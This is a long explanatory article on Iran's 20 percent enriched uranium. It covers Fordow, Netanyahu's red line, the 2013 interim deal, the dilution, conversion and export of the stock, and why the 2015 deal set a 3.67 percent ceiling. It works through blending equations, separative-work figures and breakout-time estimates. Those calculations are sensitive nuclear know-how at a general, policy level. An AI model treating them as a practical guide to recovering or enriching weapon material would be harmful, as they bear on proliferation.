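Officials kept discussing a revised swap. By October 2010 the American side was considering demanding 2,000 kg instead of 1,200. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Fuel Negotiations* criticised this demand as arbitrary. In August 2011 Salehi's successor, Fereydoun Abbasi, said Iran no longer wanted any swap.

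### The move to Fordow

Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran told the IAEA about it. The plant is inside a mountain, where it would be hard for bombs to reach, and has room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran began enriching to 20 percent there on 14 December 2011.

Production rose quickly. The Natanz pilot plant took thirty months to make 124.1 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent, while Fordow made 65.3 kg in its first eight months, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012). Between the IAEA's May and August 2012 reports, the two plants added 43.8 kg, or nearly 15 kg a month.

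Iran used only four cascades at Fordow, with 696 centrifuges in total, but eventually installed another twelve cascades there. It could have roughly quadrupled the plant's output at short notice by running them too, but it never did.

### Fuel, bargaining chip or short cut?

The IAEA (2013) reported that Iran had made 410.4 kg of 20 percent gas by November 2013. That contains about 277 kg of uranium, more than twice the load that Argentina had supplied in 1993. If Salehi's figure of 1.5 kg a month refers to uranium, the reactor needed 18 kg a year at full power, so Iran had made enough for about fifteen years. The reactor had run at lower power since the 1990s, and at that rate the uranium would last about twice as long. In mid-2012 Iran was producing the material more than six times as fast as the reactor could use it.

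Iran answered that it would soon have more reactors. In April 2011 Abbasi announced plans for four or five, all of which would need 20 percent fuel. Iran also argued that a country dependent on foreign fuel could lose its supply, as its experience with the French plant showed. Officials denied any plan to enrich above 20 percent. The Congressional Research Service quotes Abbasi as ruling it out in July 2012, even for submarines.

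Critics pointed out that Iran had started enriching to 20 percent before it could make fuel for the Tehran reactor. Mohammad Ghannadi, an Iranian nuclear official, admitted in December 2009 that home-made fuel would come too late for the patients who needed the reactor's medical isotopes. In 2006 Iran had also said that it would close the reactor once a new one at Arak, which needed no enriched uranium, was running. Fitzpatrick worried that Iran, having justified 20 percent enrichment by the reactor's need for fuel, could next justify 63 or even 90 percent by the need for uranium targets, which reactors irradiate to make medical isotopes. If inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium, Iran could blame this permitted work.

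The critics were wrong to dismiss the fuel project altogether. Fitzpatrick wrote in 2011 that Iran still had no means of making the fuel, but it produced its first fuel plates in 2012. That August the IAEA counted seven fuel items containing 20 percent uranium. A need for fuel cannot explain why Iran made so much 20 percent uranium, or why Salehi refused in May 2010 to stop even if Iran received the fuel. Nor does a rush to build a bomb explain why Iran left cascades idle at Fordow and converted gas into oxide. The record best fits the view that Iran wanted a bargaining chip, one that would also leave it closer to a weapon if talks failed.

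### The red line

On 27 September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough 20 percent uranium to enrich into material for one weapon. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following spring or summer. He argued that the world had to stop Iran before then, because the last stage of enrichment would be quick and Iran could build the rest of a bomb in a small workshop that nobody would find.

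Analysts generally put Netanyahu's threshold at 240 to 250 kg of 20 percent UF6, the range that the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* uses, though he gave no figure in kilograms. Because the threshold applied to gas, Iran could keep producing 20 percent uranium and stay below it by converting some of the gas into oxide for reactor fuel.

| IAEA report | 20 percent gas made since 2010 | Still held as gas |
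|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 145.6 kg | 101 kg |
| August 2012 | 189.4 kg | 91.4 kg |
| August 2013 | 372.5 kg | about 186 kg |
| November 2013 | 410.4 kg | 196 kg |

Without conversion, Iran would have reached 240 kg around the end of 2012. Whether Iran was deliberately respecting Netanyahu's line is less clear, because the conversion started before he spoke. According to Inter Press Service, Iran converted 43 kg in the five months before the May 2012 report and another 53.3 kg by August. It probably began the conversion for its fuel project, and the threat of an Israeli attack gave it a good reason to continue.

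Iran's 196 kg of 20 percent UF6 in November 2013 was well below the usual estimate of 240 kg for one bomb, but slightly above the theoretical minimum of about 190 kg. The minimum assumes, like the arithmetic in the previous section, that the waste has the natural concentration of uranium-235. The 240 kg figure implies a plant that leaves about 5 percent uranium-235 in its waste, which is realistic for a rushed operation.

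### The offers before Geneva

The six powers that later signed both deals made a new proposal in Baghdad in May 2012. Iran would stop enriching to 20 percent, ship its stock of that uranium abroad and shut Fordow. In return, the powers offered fuel for the reactor, medical isotopes, help with nuclear safety and spare parts for Iran's ageing airliners. They did not offer to lift the sanctions on oil and banking, which were hurting Iran's economy most. At the next round, in Moscow in June, Iran asked for recognition of its right to enrich and an end to sanctions, in exchange for cooperation that included talks on 20 percent enrichment. Each side thought the other was asking for far too much.

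The six lowered their demands at Almaty, in Kazakhstan, in February 2013. They would let Iran keep enough 20 percent uranium for the reactor and suspend work at Fordow instead of closing the plant. They also offered to ease sanctions on trade in gold and petrochemicals. Iran still wanted more, and a second round there in April ended without agreement. Hassan Rouhani, who had once led Iran's nuclear negotiations, won the presidency in June and appointed a new team under his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. Three rounds of talks that autumn produced the interim deal. It eased sanctions on gold and petrochemicals, as offered at Almaty, and on aircraft parts, as offered in Baghdad. It also released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue.

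Negotiators dealt with the 20 percent stock before centrifuge limits partly because it shortened the time Iran would need to make weapon-grade uranium. In late 2013 Iran was running about 10,200 IR-1 centrifuges. By the previous section's method, they could have enriched one bomb's worth of 20 percent gas to weapon grade in about seventeen days, compared with two months starting from 3.5 percent gas. No centrifuge limit that Iran was likely to accept would have gained as much time as quickly.

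Iran could also stop 20 percent production without giving up much. Only about a tenth of its working centrifuges were making the material, and those could switch to enriching to a lower level. Iran had said it wanted the material for reactor fuel, which other countries could supply. Capping centrifuges would have raised the much harder question of how much enrichment Iran could keep, at a time when the Security Council was still demanding that it suspend all enrichment.

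The drawback was that Iran kept its much larger stock of gas enriched up to 5 percent, and the centrifuges to enrich it further. Netanyahu called the interim deal a historic mistake and objected that it left those centrifuges in place, although he had based his own red line only on the 20 percent uranium.

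## How was the 20 percent stock eliminated?

Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent on 20 January 2014, the day the interim deal took effect. Over the next six months it eliminated its stock of 20 percent uranium gas, mixing a little over half with less enriched uranium and feeding nearly all the rest into a plant that converts it to oxide. Most of the oxide stayed in Iran for more than a year afterward. In December 2015 Iran shipped to Russia the 20 percent material it had not made into reactor fuel.

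### What the interim deal required

Under the *Joint Plan of Action*, Iran would keep half of its 20 percent stock as oxide, to make fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, and dilute the remaining 20 percent gas to at most 5 percent. It would have no reconversion line, the equipment for turning the oxide back into gas. Iran also announced that it would not enrich above 5 percent for six months.

Iran halved the 20 percent gas it still held, although the wording leaves some doubt about what it had to halve. By November 2013 it had already fed 213.5 kg of its 410.4 kg of gas into the conversion plant, so the text, read literally, could mean that the oxide half already existed and that Iran had to dilute all the remaining gas. Instead, Iran undertook to dilute half of the remaining gas within three months and convert the other half within six, according to the March issue of the IAEA's monthly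 report on the deal, *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014). As a result, Iran diluted about a quarter of all the 20 percent uranium it had ever made and sent the rest to the conversion plant.

Other clauses kept Iran from getting around the ceiling. Iran could not open new enrichment sites or feed gas into the twelve idle cascades at Fordow. It could keep testing centrifuges but not accumulate enriched uranium from the tests, so operators at Natanz recombined the product and the waste after each one. Iran also agreed to convert newly made gas enriched up to 5 percent into oxide once it had a plant that could do so.

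In return, the United States suspended sanctions on Iran's car industry, in addition to the relief on gold, petrochemicals and aircraft parts. The six powers stopped pressing Iran's remaining oil customers to buy less, and set up a payment channel for food, medicine and the tuition fees of students abroad. The EU raised tenfold the value of permitted trade that needed no special authorisation.

Iran received its $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue in eight instalments. Six, of $550 million each, were scheduled by date. The other two, of $450 million each, depended on dilution, with one due when it was half done and the other when it was finished. The Arms Control Association also notes that some payments depended on steps such as the dilution. If Iran had stopped halfway, the other side could have withheld the remaining money.

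The sums were small compared with what sanctions were costing Iran. The $4.2 billion was about 4 percent of Iran's foreign exchange holdings. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings* (2014), the text of a US government summary, puts those holdings at about $100 billion, most of it inaccessible or restricted.

### Disconnecting the cascades

Iran had made its 20 percent uranium in six cascades, two at the Natanz pilot plant and four at Fordow. It had connected them in pairs so that one cascade could recover uranium-235 from the other's waste gas. By 20 January the six cascades had turned 3,437 kg of low-enriched gas into 447.8 kg of 20 percent gas, according to the IAEA. If the low-enriched gas averaged 3.5 percent uranium-235, the final waste contained only about 1.1 percent. Without the second cascade in each pair, more uranium-235 would have stayed in the waste, and Iran would have needed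 more low-enriched gas to make each kilogram of 20 percent gas.

The interim deal banned connections between cascades at Fordow, and Iran also separated the two cascades at Natanz. A single cascade can still enrich uranium to 20 percent, as Iran's first one did in early 2010 before Iran linked it to a second.

A cascade that enriches uranium from 3.5 to 19.75 percent multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 6.8. If it does the same to natural uranium, the product is about 4.6 percent enriched, just under the interim deal's 5 percent limit. On 20 January Iran switched all six cascades to natural uranium, so it could keep them running without breaking the limit.

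The disconnection was useful mainly because inspectors could check it. The IAEA added surveillance the same day to confirm that the cascades stayed separate, and its inspectors had daily access to both plants. To make 20 percent uranium as efficiently as before, Iran would have had to reconnect the pipes and change the feed in rooms that the IAEA was watching. But Iran had not given up the option permanently, and in February 2014 it told the IAEA that the measures were "temporarily taken during the first step" of the deal.

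Some critics objected that the centrifuges kept running. In *Update on Iran's Nuclear Program*, written for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, Misztal (2014) reported that Iran was making 3.5 percent uranium nearly 15 percent faster than before the deal. By his figures, about 19 kg of the 176.5 kg of uranium produced each month came from the six converted cascades. He accepted that Iran was complying but thought the extra output partly offset the loss of the 20 percent stock.

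Iran promised to convert newly made gas into oxide to keep the stock from growing. It had said the conversion plant would open in December 2013, but the plant did not start processing enriched gas until July 2014. Meanwhile, the stock of gas enriched up to 5 percent grew from 7,609 kg in February to 8,475 kg in May. Iran then fed 1,505 kg into the plant, which brought the stock back to roughly its January level. The deal kept Iran's stock of low-enriched gas from growing much, at least in the first six months, but it left Iran with enough for several bombs.

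### From 209 kg to less than one

Iran kept making 20 percent uranium until the last permitted day. Between the IAEA's November 2013 report and 20 January 2014, it produced 37.4 kg of gas and fed about 24 kg into the conversion plant. Its stock of gas therefore rose from 196 kg to 209.1 kg, which contained about 141 kg of uranium.

The table tracks that stock through the IAEA's reports. Figures the agency did not give were calculated by subtraction from those it did. All weights are of UF6.

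| Date in 2014 | Diluted so far | Fed into conversion so far | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | none | none | 209.1 kg |
| Mid-February | 22.9 kg | 25.6 kg | 160.6 kg |
| Mid-March | 74.6 kg | 31.7 kg | 102.8 kg |
| May | 104.6 kg | 66.1 kg | 38.4 kg |
| 19 June | 104.6 kg | 100 kg | 4.5 kg |
| 20 July | 108.4 kg | 100 kg | 0.7 kg |

Iran diluted some of the gas at the Natanz pilot plant and converted the rest at the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant in Isfahan. It focused first on dilution, which had the earlier deadline. Dilution went fastest between early February and mid-March, when Iran diluted more than 50 kg in five weeks, and it finished on 14 April, six days early. Iran converted very little gas during those weeks but then sped up. In May the IAEA found 38.4 kg of gas left. By 19 June Iran had put the full 100 kg into the conversion plant, and the IAEA confirmed this in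 its report the next day.

The remaining few kilograms were mostly residue stuck in storage cylinders. Iran had undertaken to convert this too, but it diluted it instead. In its August 2014 report, the IAEA accounted for the whole stock:

- 104.56 kg diluted by 14 April
- 3.81 kg of cylinder residue, diluted later
- 100 kg fed into conversion
- 0.63 kg under IAEA seal in Iran's enrichment plants, where it had served as reference material for measuring instruments
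- 0.1 kg in samples that the IAEA had taken

These amounts add up to exactly 209.1 kg, which is good evidence that none of the declared gas went missing. The match does not rule out an undeclared stock elsewhere, and throughout 2014 the IAEA repeated that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material.

### What dilution undoes

Dilution needs no centrifuges. Operators mix the enriched gas with gas of a lower enrichment level, and the result lies between the two. The total amount of uranium-235 must be the same before and after mixing. Suppose they start with H kilograms of uranium at enrichment h and add D kilograms at enrichment d to reach a target t. Then:

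H × h + D × d = (H + D) × t

Rearranging gives the amount of weaker uranium needed for each kilogram of the original:

D / H = (h − t) / (t − d)

Diluting 1 kg of 20 percent uranium to 5 percent takes (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.05 − 0.00711), or 3.5, kg of natural uranium and produces 4.5 kg of 5 percent uranium. Diluting it to 3.67 percent would take 5.5 kg of natural uranium.

No uranium-235 disappears in this process. The original kilogram contained 200 grams of it, and the 4.5 kg of mixture contains 225 grams, since the natural uranium brings some too. What Iran lost was part of the work of separation, and the value function from the section on enrichment work shows how much. V is 0.83 at 20 percent, 2.65 at 5 percent and 4.87 at the natural level. Separating the mixture back into 1 kg at 20 percent and 3.5 kg of natural uranium takes:

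0.8 + 17.0 − 11.9 = 5.9 SWU

Producing one kilogram of 20 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 38 separative work units (SWU) if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Diluting that kilogram to 5 percent undoes only about 15 percent of the work, or roughly 6 SWU.

The 108.4 kg of gas that Iran diluted contained about 73 kg of uranium. Enriching it back to 20 percent would have taken about 435 separative work units (SWU), or about two and a half weeks of work by all the centrifuges Iran was running at the time.

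Iran may have lost even less than this. Diluting 108.4 kg of the 20 percent gas to 5 percent with natural uranium would have produced nearly 490 kg. But the IAEA's November report, circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014), listed only 115.6 kg of low-enriched gas as coming from dilution. The most likely explanation is that Iran mixed the 20 percent gas mainly with gas it had already enriched to about 3.5 percent. The IAEA had already counted that gas as low-enriched uranium, so the dilution added little more to that count than the weight of the 20 percent gas itself.

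If Iran diluted the 20 percent uranium with 3.5 percent uranium, each kilogram needed about 10 kg of the latter to reach 5 percent. Separating the two again would take about 2.5 SWU per kilogram of 20 percent uranium, compared with 5.9 if Iran had used natural uranium, because less separative work is lost when the enrichment levels being mixed are closer. Iran could have recovered all the 20 percent gas it diluted with about a week of enrichment.

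Dilution still lengthened Iran's breakout time. Once the 20 percent gas was gone, Iran's quickest route to a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium took about two months instead of seventeen days. Iran would also have had to change the feed, and probably the piping, before it could begin, while inspectors visited daily.

### Oxide, scrap and fuel

The World Nuclear News headline *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* was true only of the gas. The uranium that went through the conversion plant became oxide but was still enriched to 20 percent, so none of the separation work was lost. The oxide would have had to be chemically converted back to gas before it could be fed into a centrifuge.

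The conversion plant was also rather wasteful, with nearly a quarter of the uranium ending up as scrap. From the time it opened until October 2014, Iran fed in 337.2 kg of 20 percent gas, which contained 227.6 kg of uranium. The IAEA verified that 162.8 kg had become oxide and that 54.4 kg was in solid and liquid scrap. The remaining 10.4 kg was still in the equipment or in waste. The scrap was not ready to make into fuel, but Iran could have reprocessed it.

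To make fuel, workers mix the oxide powder with aluminium, form the mixture into thin plates and assemble the plates into bundles. A standard bundle for the Tehran reactor holds about 1.4 kg of uranium. By October 2014 Iran had made 30 bundles of the reactor's normal types and an experimental bundle.

Each step makes it harder to return the uranium to gas. Oxide powder has to react with fluorine compounds. Iran knew how to do this, since its conversion facility at Isfahan had made 550 tonnes of UF6 from natural uranium. But for 20 percent uranium it would have needed a line with smaller vessels, because too much of the material in one place can start a chain reaction. With finished plates, workers must first dissolve them and separate the uranium from the aluminium. Once the fuel has been in a running reactor, it is so radioactive that they have to do all of this behind heavy shielding.

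These differences explain the terms of the first extension. The parties had not reached a final agreement by July 2014, so they extended the interim deal to 24 November. Iran promised to turn all its 20 percent oxide into reactor fuel eventually, and 25 kg of it within those four months. The US summary gives two reasons: making bomb material from fuel would take longer than making it from powder, and the IAEA could detect the attempt more easily. The summary calls such an attempt "an unambiguous sign of an intent to produce a weapon". A state has no obvious civilian reason to dissolve fresh fuel plates, though it can give innocent reasons for moving powder.

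Iran received another $2.8 billion for the four months, the same monthly rate as before. The IAEA took on monitoring the fuel production, and its *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) put the cost of all the agency's work under the extension at about 2.3 million euros.

In the same extension, Iran agreed to dilute a large stock of uranium enriched to up to 2 percent back to the natural level. Part of the stock was waste from making 20 percent uranium. Albright and Izewicz's *Evaluating Iran's Stock of Less than Five Percent Low Enriched Uranium* reports that Iran turned 4,118 kg of it into 7,706 kg of natural uranium. Natural uranium cannot dilute anything to its own level, so Iran must have added depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium contained 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, the blending equation gives an average of about 1 percent for the original material.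 That material would have been slightly better enrichment feed than natural uranium, so eliminating it was a small precaution.

The fuel target caused more trouble. By mid-October Iran had used 17.1 kg of oxide in fuel production since 20 July. But Albright and Izewicz reported in *Revisiting Iran's Stock of Near 20 Percent LEU* that the fuel bundles contained only about 5 kg more uranium than in May. The rest might have been in the production line, in scrap or in storage. They asked the negotiators to clarify whether Iran had promised to put 25 kg into finished fuel or only into the process of making it.

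The US summary refers to material "fabricated into fuel", which supports the stricter reading, but the IAEA's reports counted oxide that Iran had "used" for making fuel. The US government did not treat the gap as a violation. When the parties extended the deal again on 24 November, Secretary of State John Kerry said that Iran had met all its obligations, the Arms Control Association reports. The second extension ran to 30 June 2015 and required Iran to turn another 35 kg of oxide into fuel.

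### Could Iran have used the oxide for a bomb?

Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thought the deal had left too much 20 percent uranium in Iran. *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* (Albright and Izewicz, July 2014) argued that reconversion was straightforward and would take only months. It called for any long-term agreement to cut the stock below 100 kg, by diluting the material or shipping it abroad.

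A November estimate put the amount of uranium Iran could recover at about 206 kg. This included 162.8 kg in oxide and 43 kg from scrap and equipment, assuming that Iran could recover about 70 percent of the scrap and half of the uranium in the equipment. The total is equivalent to about 300 kg of UF6, more than the 240 to 250 kg that analysts usually consider enough for one bomb.

Before the July paper, the Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran had no reconversion line and had promised not to build one. It added that, according to some experts, reconversion could lose up to 30 percent of the material. In a later overview, the association wrote that the IAEA would know of any attempt at reconversion. Inspectors had checked the Isfahan fuel plant in February and October 2014 and found no reconversion line.

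The 206 kg also overstates what Iran could easily have used, because it includes about 39 kg already in reactor fuel, of which nearly 18 kg had been in the running reactor. Without the fuel, the total is about 167 kg of uranium, or 247 kg of UF6, which is still enough for one bomb by the usual estimate. If Iran lost 30 percent of that in reconversion, it would have about 117 kg of uranium, less than the theoretical minimum of 129 kg.

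But Iran could have made up a shortfall of that size from its stock of about 8 tonnes of low-enriched gas. How long reconversion would take and whether anyone would detect it therefore matter more than whether the oxide amounted to slightly more or slightly less than one bomb's worth.

The critics' case is weaker on timing. If Iran needed months to turn the oxide back into gas, it would have had little reason to wait, because its centrifuges could make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from its low-enriched gas in about two months. Using the oxide in the declared plants would therefore have saved little or no time. The oxide would have been more useful in a small secret plant, because a plant fed with 20 percent uranium needs far fewer centrifuges.

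To use the oxide in a secret reconversion line, Iran would have had to remove it from a building that inspectors visited. The IAEA had weighed and recorded the oxide, so inspectors would probably have noticed it was missing even if they never found the line. But the warning might have come late, because Iran could have built the line and an enrichment plant beforehand.

Albright and Izewicz pointed out that turning all the oxide into fuel would have reduced the danger but not removed it. Iran also could not irradiate the whole stock, because the Tehran reactor is small. They expected it to use less than the equivalent of tens of kilograms of UF6 over the next several years. The remaining choices were to dilute the surplus or send it out of the country, and the 2015 deal allowed both.

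### What happened to the rest

Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran had three options for oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent: make it into fuel plates for the Tehran reactor, sell it abroad, or dilute it to 3.67 percent or less. Iran had to sell abroad or dilute any scrap that was unsuitable for fuel, and its only option for defective plates was to sell them abroad. The buyer was supposed to send back an equivalent amount of natural uranium.

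The deal also addressed Iran's original argument for making 20 percent uranium, which was that it needed fuel for the reactor. Iran would look for a foreign supplier of finished fuel. If it found none, the other parties would provide 19.75 percent uranium oxide for the life of the reactor, in batches of about 5 kg at most. Before each new delivery, the IAEA had to verify that Iran had mixed the previous batch with aluminium for fuel or made it into targets for medical isotopes. Any scrap had to leave the country or be diluted within six months.

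A batch of that size contains less than a twentieth of the uranium needed for a bomb. The 2015 deal thus allowed an exception to its 3.67 percent ceiling but kept the amount of loose 20 percent powder very small.

On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium materials. Kerry announced that the cargo included all of Iran's 20 percent material that was not already in fuel plates for the Tehran reactor. Iran received natural uranium in exchange.

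Unlike dilution and conversion, export removed the uranium-235 from Iran. To replace the stock, Iran would have had to enrich more uranium from the start, with the smaller number of centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed.

Small amounts of enriched uranium remained in laboratory equipment and waste. The parties' Joint Commission decided that some of this material, including some enriched to nearly 20 percent, was unrecoverable and need not count towards the 300 kg limit on Iran's stock. The parties at first kept these decisions confidential.

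In September 2016 David Albright's institute revealed the Joint Commission's decisions and called them exemptions from the deal. It objected that outsiders could not judge their importance without knowing the quantities. The US State Department replied that the commission had not loosened Iran's commitments. The parties published the decisions that December.

There were good practical reasons for a rule of this kind. Uranium sticks to pipes and filters in every conversion plant, and a limit that counted every gram would have forced Iran to dismantle equipment to recover material of little use to a weapon maker. The objection to secrecy was stronger, since whether uranium is "unrecoverable" depends on how much effort a state is willing to make to recover it. For reactor fuel made in Iran, the deal at least gave the commission some guidance. The commission's experts were to set technical criteria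 for whether a material could readily be converted back to UF6, and the text suggests impurities or a chemical form that is hard to convert as possible safeguards.

The commission faced the same question in January 2017, over low-enriched uranium stuck in the pipes of the Isfahan plant that had begun converting low-enriched gas in July 2014. After Iran flushed out what it could, the commission agreed that the residue was unrecoverable and would no longer count towards the limit.

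## Why 3.67 percent, and what does the rule say?

The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent for fifteen years, until January 2031. The clauses that set this figure give no reason for it. It is slightly above the 3.5 percent Iran was already producing and close to the level of the most enriched fuel in the first load of Iran's power reactor. It is also the same as the fuel limit for a research reactor that Iran agreed to rebuild. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no such ceiling, so only the deal bound Iran to this limit.

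### What the text requires

In the main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran promises to "keep its level of uranium enrichment at up to 3.67%" for fifteen years, and Annex I repeats the promise. *The Final Deal* (2015), the United States Institute of Peace's copy of the agreement with its annexes, dates the fifteen years from the day the parties began to carry out the deal, which was 16 January 2016. The rule allows no averaging or margin for error, so one batch at 3.8 percent would have broken it. It applied at a single site because Iran also promised to enrich only at Natanz and to keep no nuclear material at Fordow.

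The same figure appears in two other limits. Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to 3.67 percent, and had to sell any excess abroad in return for natural uranium or dilute it to the natural level. The reactor at Arak, which Iran had designed for natural uranium, would instead use fuel enriched up to 3.67 percent.

| Provision of the 2015 deal | Enrichment level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
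| Enrichment in Iran | Up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of 300 kg of UF6, or the equivalent | Up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Fuel for the rebuilt Arak reactor | Up to 3.67 percent | No end date |
| Imported oxide for the Tehran Research Reactor | 19.75 percent | Life of the reactor |
| Ban on producing or acquiring highly enriched uranium | 20 percent or more | 15 years |

The ceiling applied to uranium that Iran enriched itself. Other clauses governed imports and allowed Iran to buy finished reactor fuel enriched above 3.67 percent but below 20 percent. The cap of 5,060 centrifuges was to last ten years, while the ceiling and the stock limit were to last fifteen.

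### Where the number came from

The figure became public on 2 April 2015, when the negotiators announced the outline of a final deal in Lausanne, Switzerland. Their joint statement promised a limit on the level of enrichment but gave no number. A White House fact sheet issued the same day stated that Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for at least fifteen years and would cut its low-enriched stock from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. The final deal in July kept both limits.

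Lowering the ceiling from the interim deal's 5 percent to 3.67 percent added only about three weeks to Iran's breakout time, which doesn't explain why the limit was set to two decimal places. Three other explanations fit the number, some better than others.

One possible explanation is the fuel for Bushehr, a Russian-built plant on the Gulf coast that was Iran's only power reactor in 2015. Its first load contained fuel at several enrichment levels, the highest about 3.6 percent, so a ceiling of 3.67 percent would have been just high enough for Iran to make this fuel itself. But the deal did not need to allow for this, because Russia made Bushehr's fuel and the annex exempts Russian fuel assemblies from the stock limit. If the negotiators had wanted a ceiling for power reactors in general, they could have kept 5 percent, since most use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent.

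The Arak reactor is the only reactor that the text connects with the 3.67 percent figure, and its fuel matches that figure exactly. The annex specifies a core of about 350 kg of uranium oxide enriched "up to 3.67 percent". But the negotiators seem to have settled the ceiling first and then had the reactor designed to fit under it. "Up to" expresses a limit, whereas a reactor's designers would normally state the enrichment the core needs. The annex also allows adjustments to the design, and the April White House fact sheet gave the enrichment ceiling but no figure for Arak's fuel.

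The third explanation is that Iran was already enriching uranium to about 3.5 percent. Its cascades were set up for that level, so a ceiling slightly above it required no new piping. A limit of exactly 3.5 percent would have led to accidental violations, because a cascade's output always varies slightly. In 2006, one Iranian cascade had reached 3.6 percent.

Most likely, Iran's existing practice set the range, and Bushehr's fuel made a figure in that range easy to defend as civilian. This is an inference from the numbers, and a negotiator's account could overturn it. It also doesn't explain why the ceiling is 3.67 percent rather than 3.65 or 3.7, which would have served equally well.

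### What a civilian level achieves

A ceiling at the level of reactor fuel is easier to enforce politically than an arbitrary one. Under the deal, Iran had no declared use for domestically enriched uranium above 3.67 percent, because any richer fuel would come from abroad. If inspectors had found a batch at 6 percent, Iran would have had to explain it, and other governments could have objected without first proving that Iran wanted a bomb.

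A ceiling based on reactor fuel is also harder to negotiate upwards, because a government that wants a higher limit has to name a reactor that needs richer fuel, and the other side can offer to supply that fuel instead. If the limit were arbitrary, the government could present a rise from 5 to 6 percent as a small concession.

In 2010, Iran justified enriching uranium to 20 percent by saying the Tehran Research Reactor needed the fuel. The 2015 deal answered this by promising foreign fuel or, failing that, small batches of 19.75 percent uranium oxide for Iran to make into fuel. It also addressed a timing problem that had helped cause the 2009 fuel swap to fail, when Iran was already running short of fuel. Under the annex, Iran gives notice two years before the reactor's fuel runs out, so that the oxide arrives at least six months before then.

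For a while the arrangement took away Iran's reason to enrich further. While Iran was still in the deal, its nuclear chief said that it did not need 20 percent enrichment "for now" because it had enough of the material for some years, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. In the same remarks he pointed out that Iran could leave the deal, drop the 300 kg limit and make fuel for Arak. The deal had given Iran's enrichment plant a civilian purpose, and he was using that purpose as a reason to exceed one of the deal's limits.

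### How thin the civilian need was

Iran did not need 3.67 percent uranium either, at least not soon. Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out a year before the deal in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr* (2014) that under a 1992 understanding, Russia was to supply fuel for the Bushehr reactor's whole life. He added that Iran could not have replaced Russia as the supplier, because it had built up its enrichment plants while neglecting the other skills needed to make fuel, and it lacked the necessary intellectual property. Even if Iran enriched enough uranium, it would still depend on Russia to turn it into fuel that Bushehr could use.

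The plant that the deal allowed was also far too small to fuel a power reactor. Making 1 kg of 3.67 percent uranium takes about 4.7 SWU, so 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, with a combined capacity of 4,500 SWU a year, could produce a little under a tonne annually. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year, which would take roughly 100,000 of these machines to produce. The permitted stock contained 202.8 kg of uranium, about 1 percent of a year's fuel, and the plant could have produced that much in eleven weeks. Iran had to export anything beyond that or dilute it back to natural uranium.

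Iranian leaders drew the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch and asked for more machines. Hibbs put their declared requirement at the equivalent of 240,000 first-generation centrifuges, and thought it did not remotely reflect Iran's "practical needs", the interim deal's standard for the size of the programme. As a compromise, he proposed that Iran enrich a limited amount of uranium for Bushehr, at first with about 10,000 SWU a year, and ship it to the Russian fuel maker TVEL. The powers and Iran would compensate Russia's industry for the lost sales. By the same arithmetic, this would have covered only about a tenth of the reactor's yearly fuel, but all the uranium enriched under the plan would have left Iran. The 2015 deal capped the plant at about half that capacity and did not assign its output to Bushehr.

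The Arak reactor is the better argument that Iran had a real need for enriched uranium. The redesign switched the reactor from natural to enriched uranium, creating a domestic use for Natanz's output on a suitable scale. A full core of 350 kg of oxide contains about 308 kg of uranium, and the permitted plant would need about four months to produce that much at 3.67 percent. The reactor was redesigned because the original would have produced large amounts of plutonium, the other material used in bombs. The new one would make as little plutonium as possible and run at no more than 20 megawatts.

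Even so, the need was years away. The reactor did not yet exist, and an international partnership was to make its first core outside Iran, with only later cores made in Iran. One core also contains one and a half times as much uranium as the stock limit allowed. Fuel made in Iran would be exempt from that limit only if it met the Joint Commission's criteria for being hard to convert back into UF6.

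### Other uses, other ceilings

A ceiling based on civilian need has to account for needs above 3.67 percent. Iran had already used one of these, medical isotopes, to justify enriching to 20 percent. Ship propulsion is a harder case because a state can cite a precedent for almost any enrichment level. French submarines run on low-enriched uranium, while American and British ones use weapon-grade uranium. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while it powers a submarine, once the state and the agency have agreed on the arrangements. A naval programme could therefore give a state a reason to enrich further and to keep inspectors away from the enriched uranium.

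Reactor technology is moving in the same direction. If advanced power reactors that need richer fuel become common, "the level of reactor fuel" will no longer mean 3 to 5 percent. The 2015 deal partly addressed this in advance. Iran stated that its future power and research reactors would use only light water, as most existing power reactors do. That made it harder for Iran to justify richer fuel by ordering a different kind of power reactor, although light-water research reactors such as Tehran's can still use 20 percent.

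A limit tied to civilian need becomes weaker as the definition of need gets broader. Crisis Group reports that when an interviewer asked whether Iran would go beyond 60 percent if talks failed, the head of its atomic energy organisation said no, explaining that Iran's enrichment served its industry and consumers. No power reactor uses 60 percent uranium. A purpose that general could justify any level, so a civilian ceiling works only if it refers to a list of particular reactors that the parties agree on.

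### What the treaty leaves open

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no percentage limit on enrichment. It recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and bans the making of weapons. The Iranian diplomat Kazem Gharibabadi said in 2026, in remarks that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published, that the legal test is therefore whether a state diverts nuclear material or activities to military purposes.

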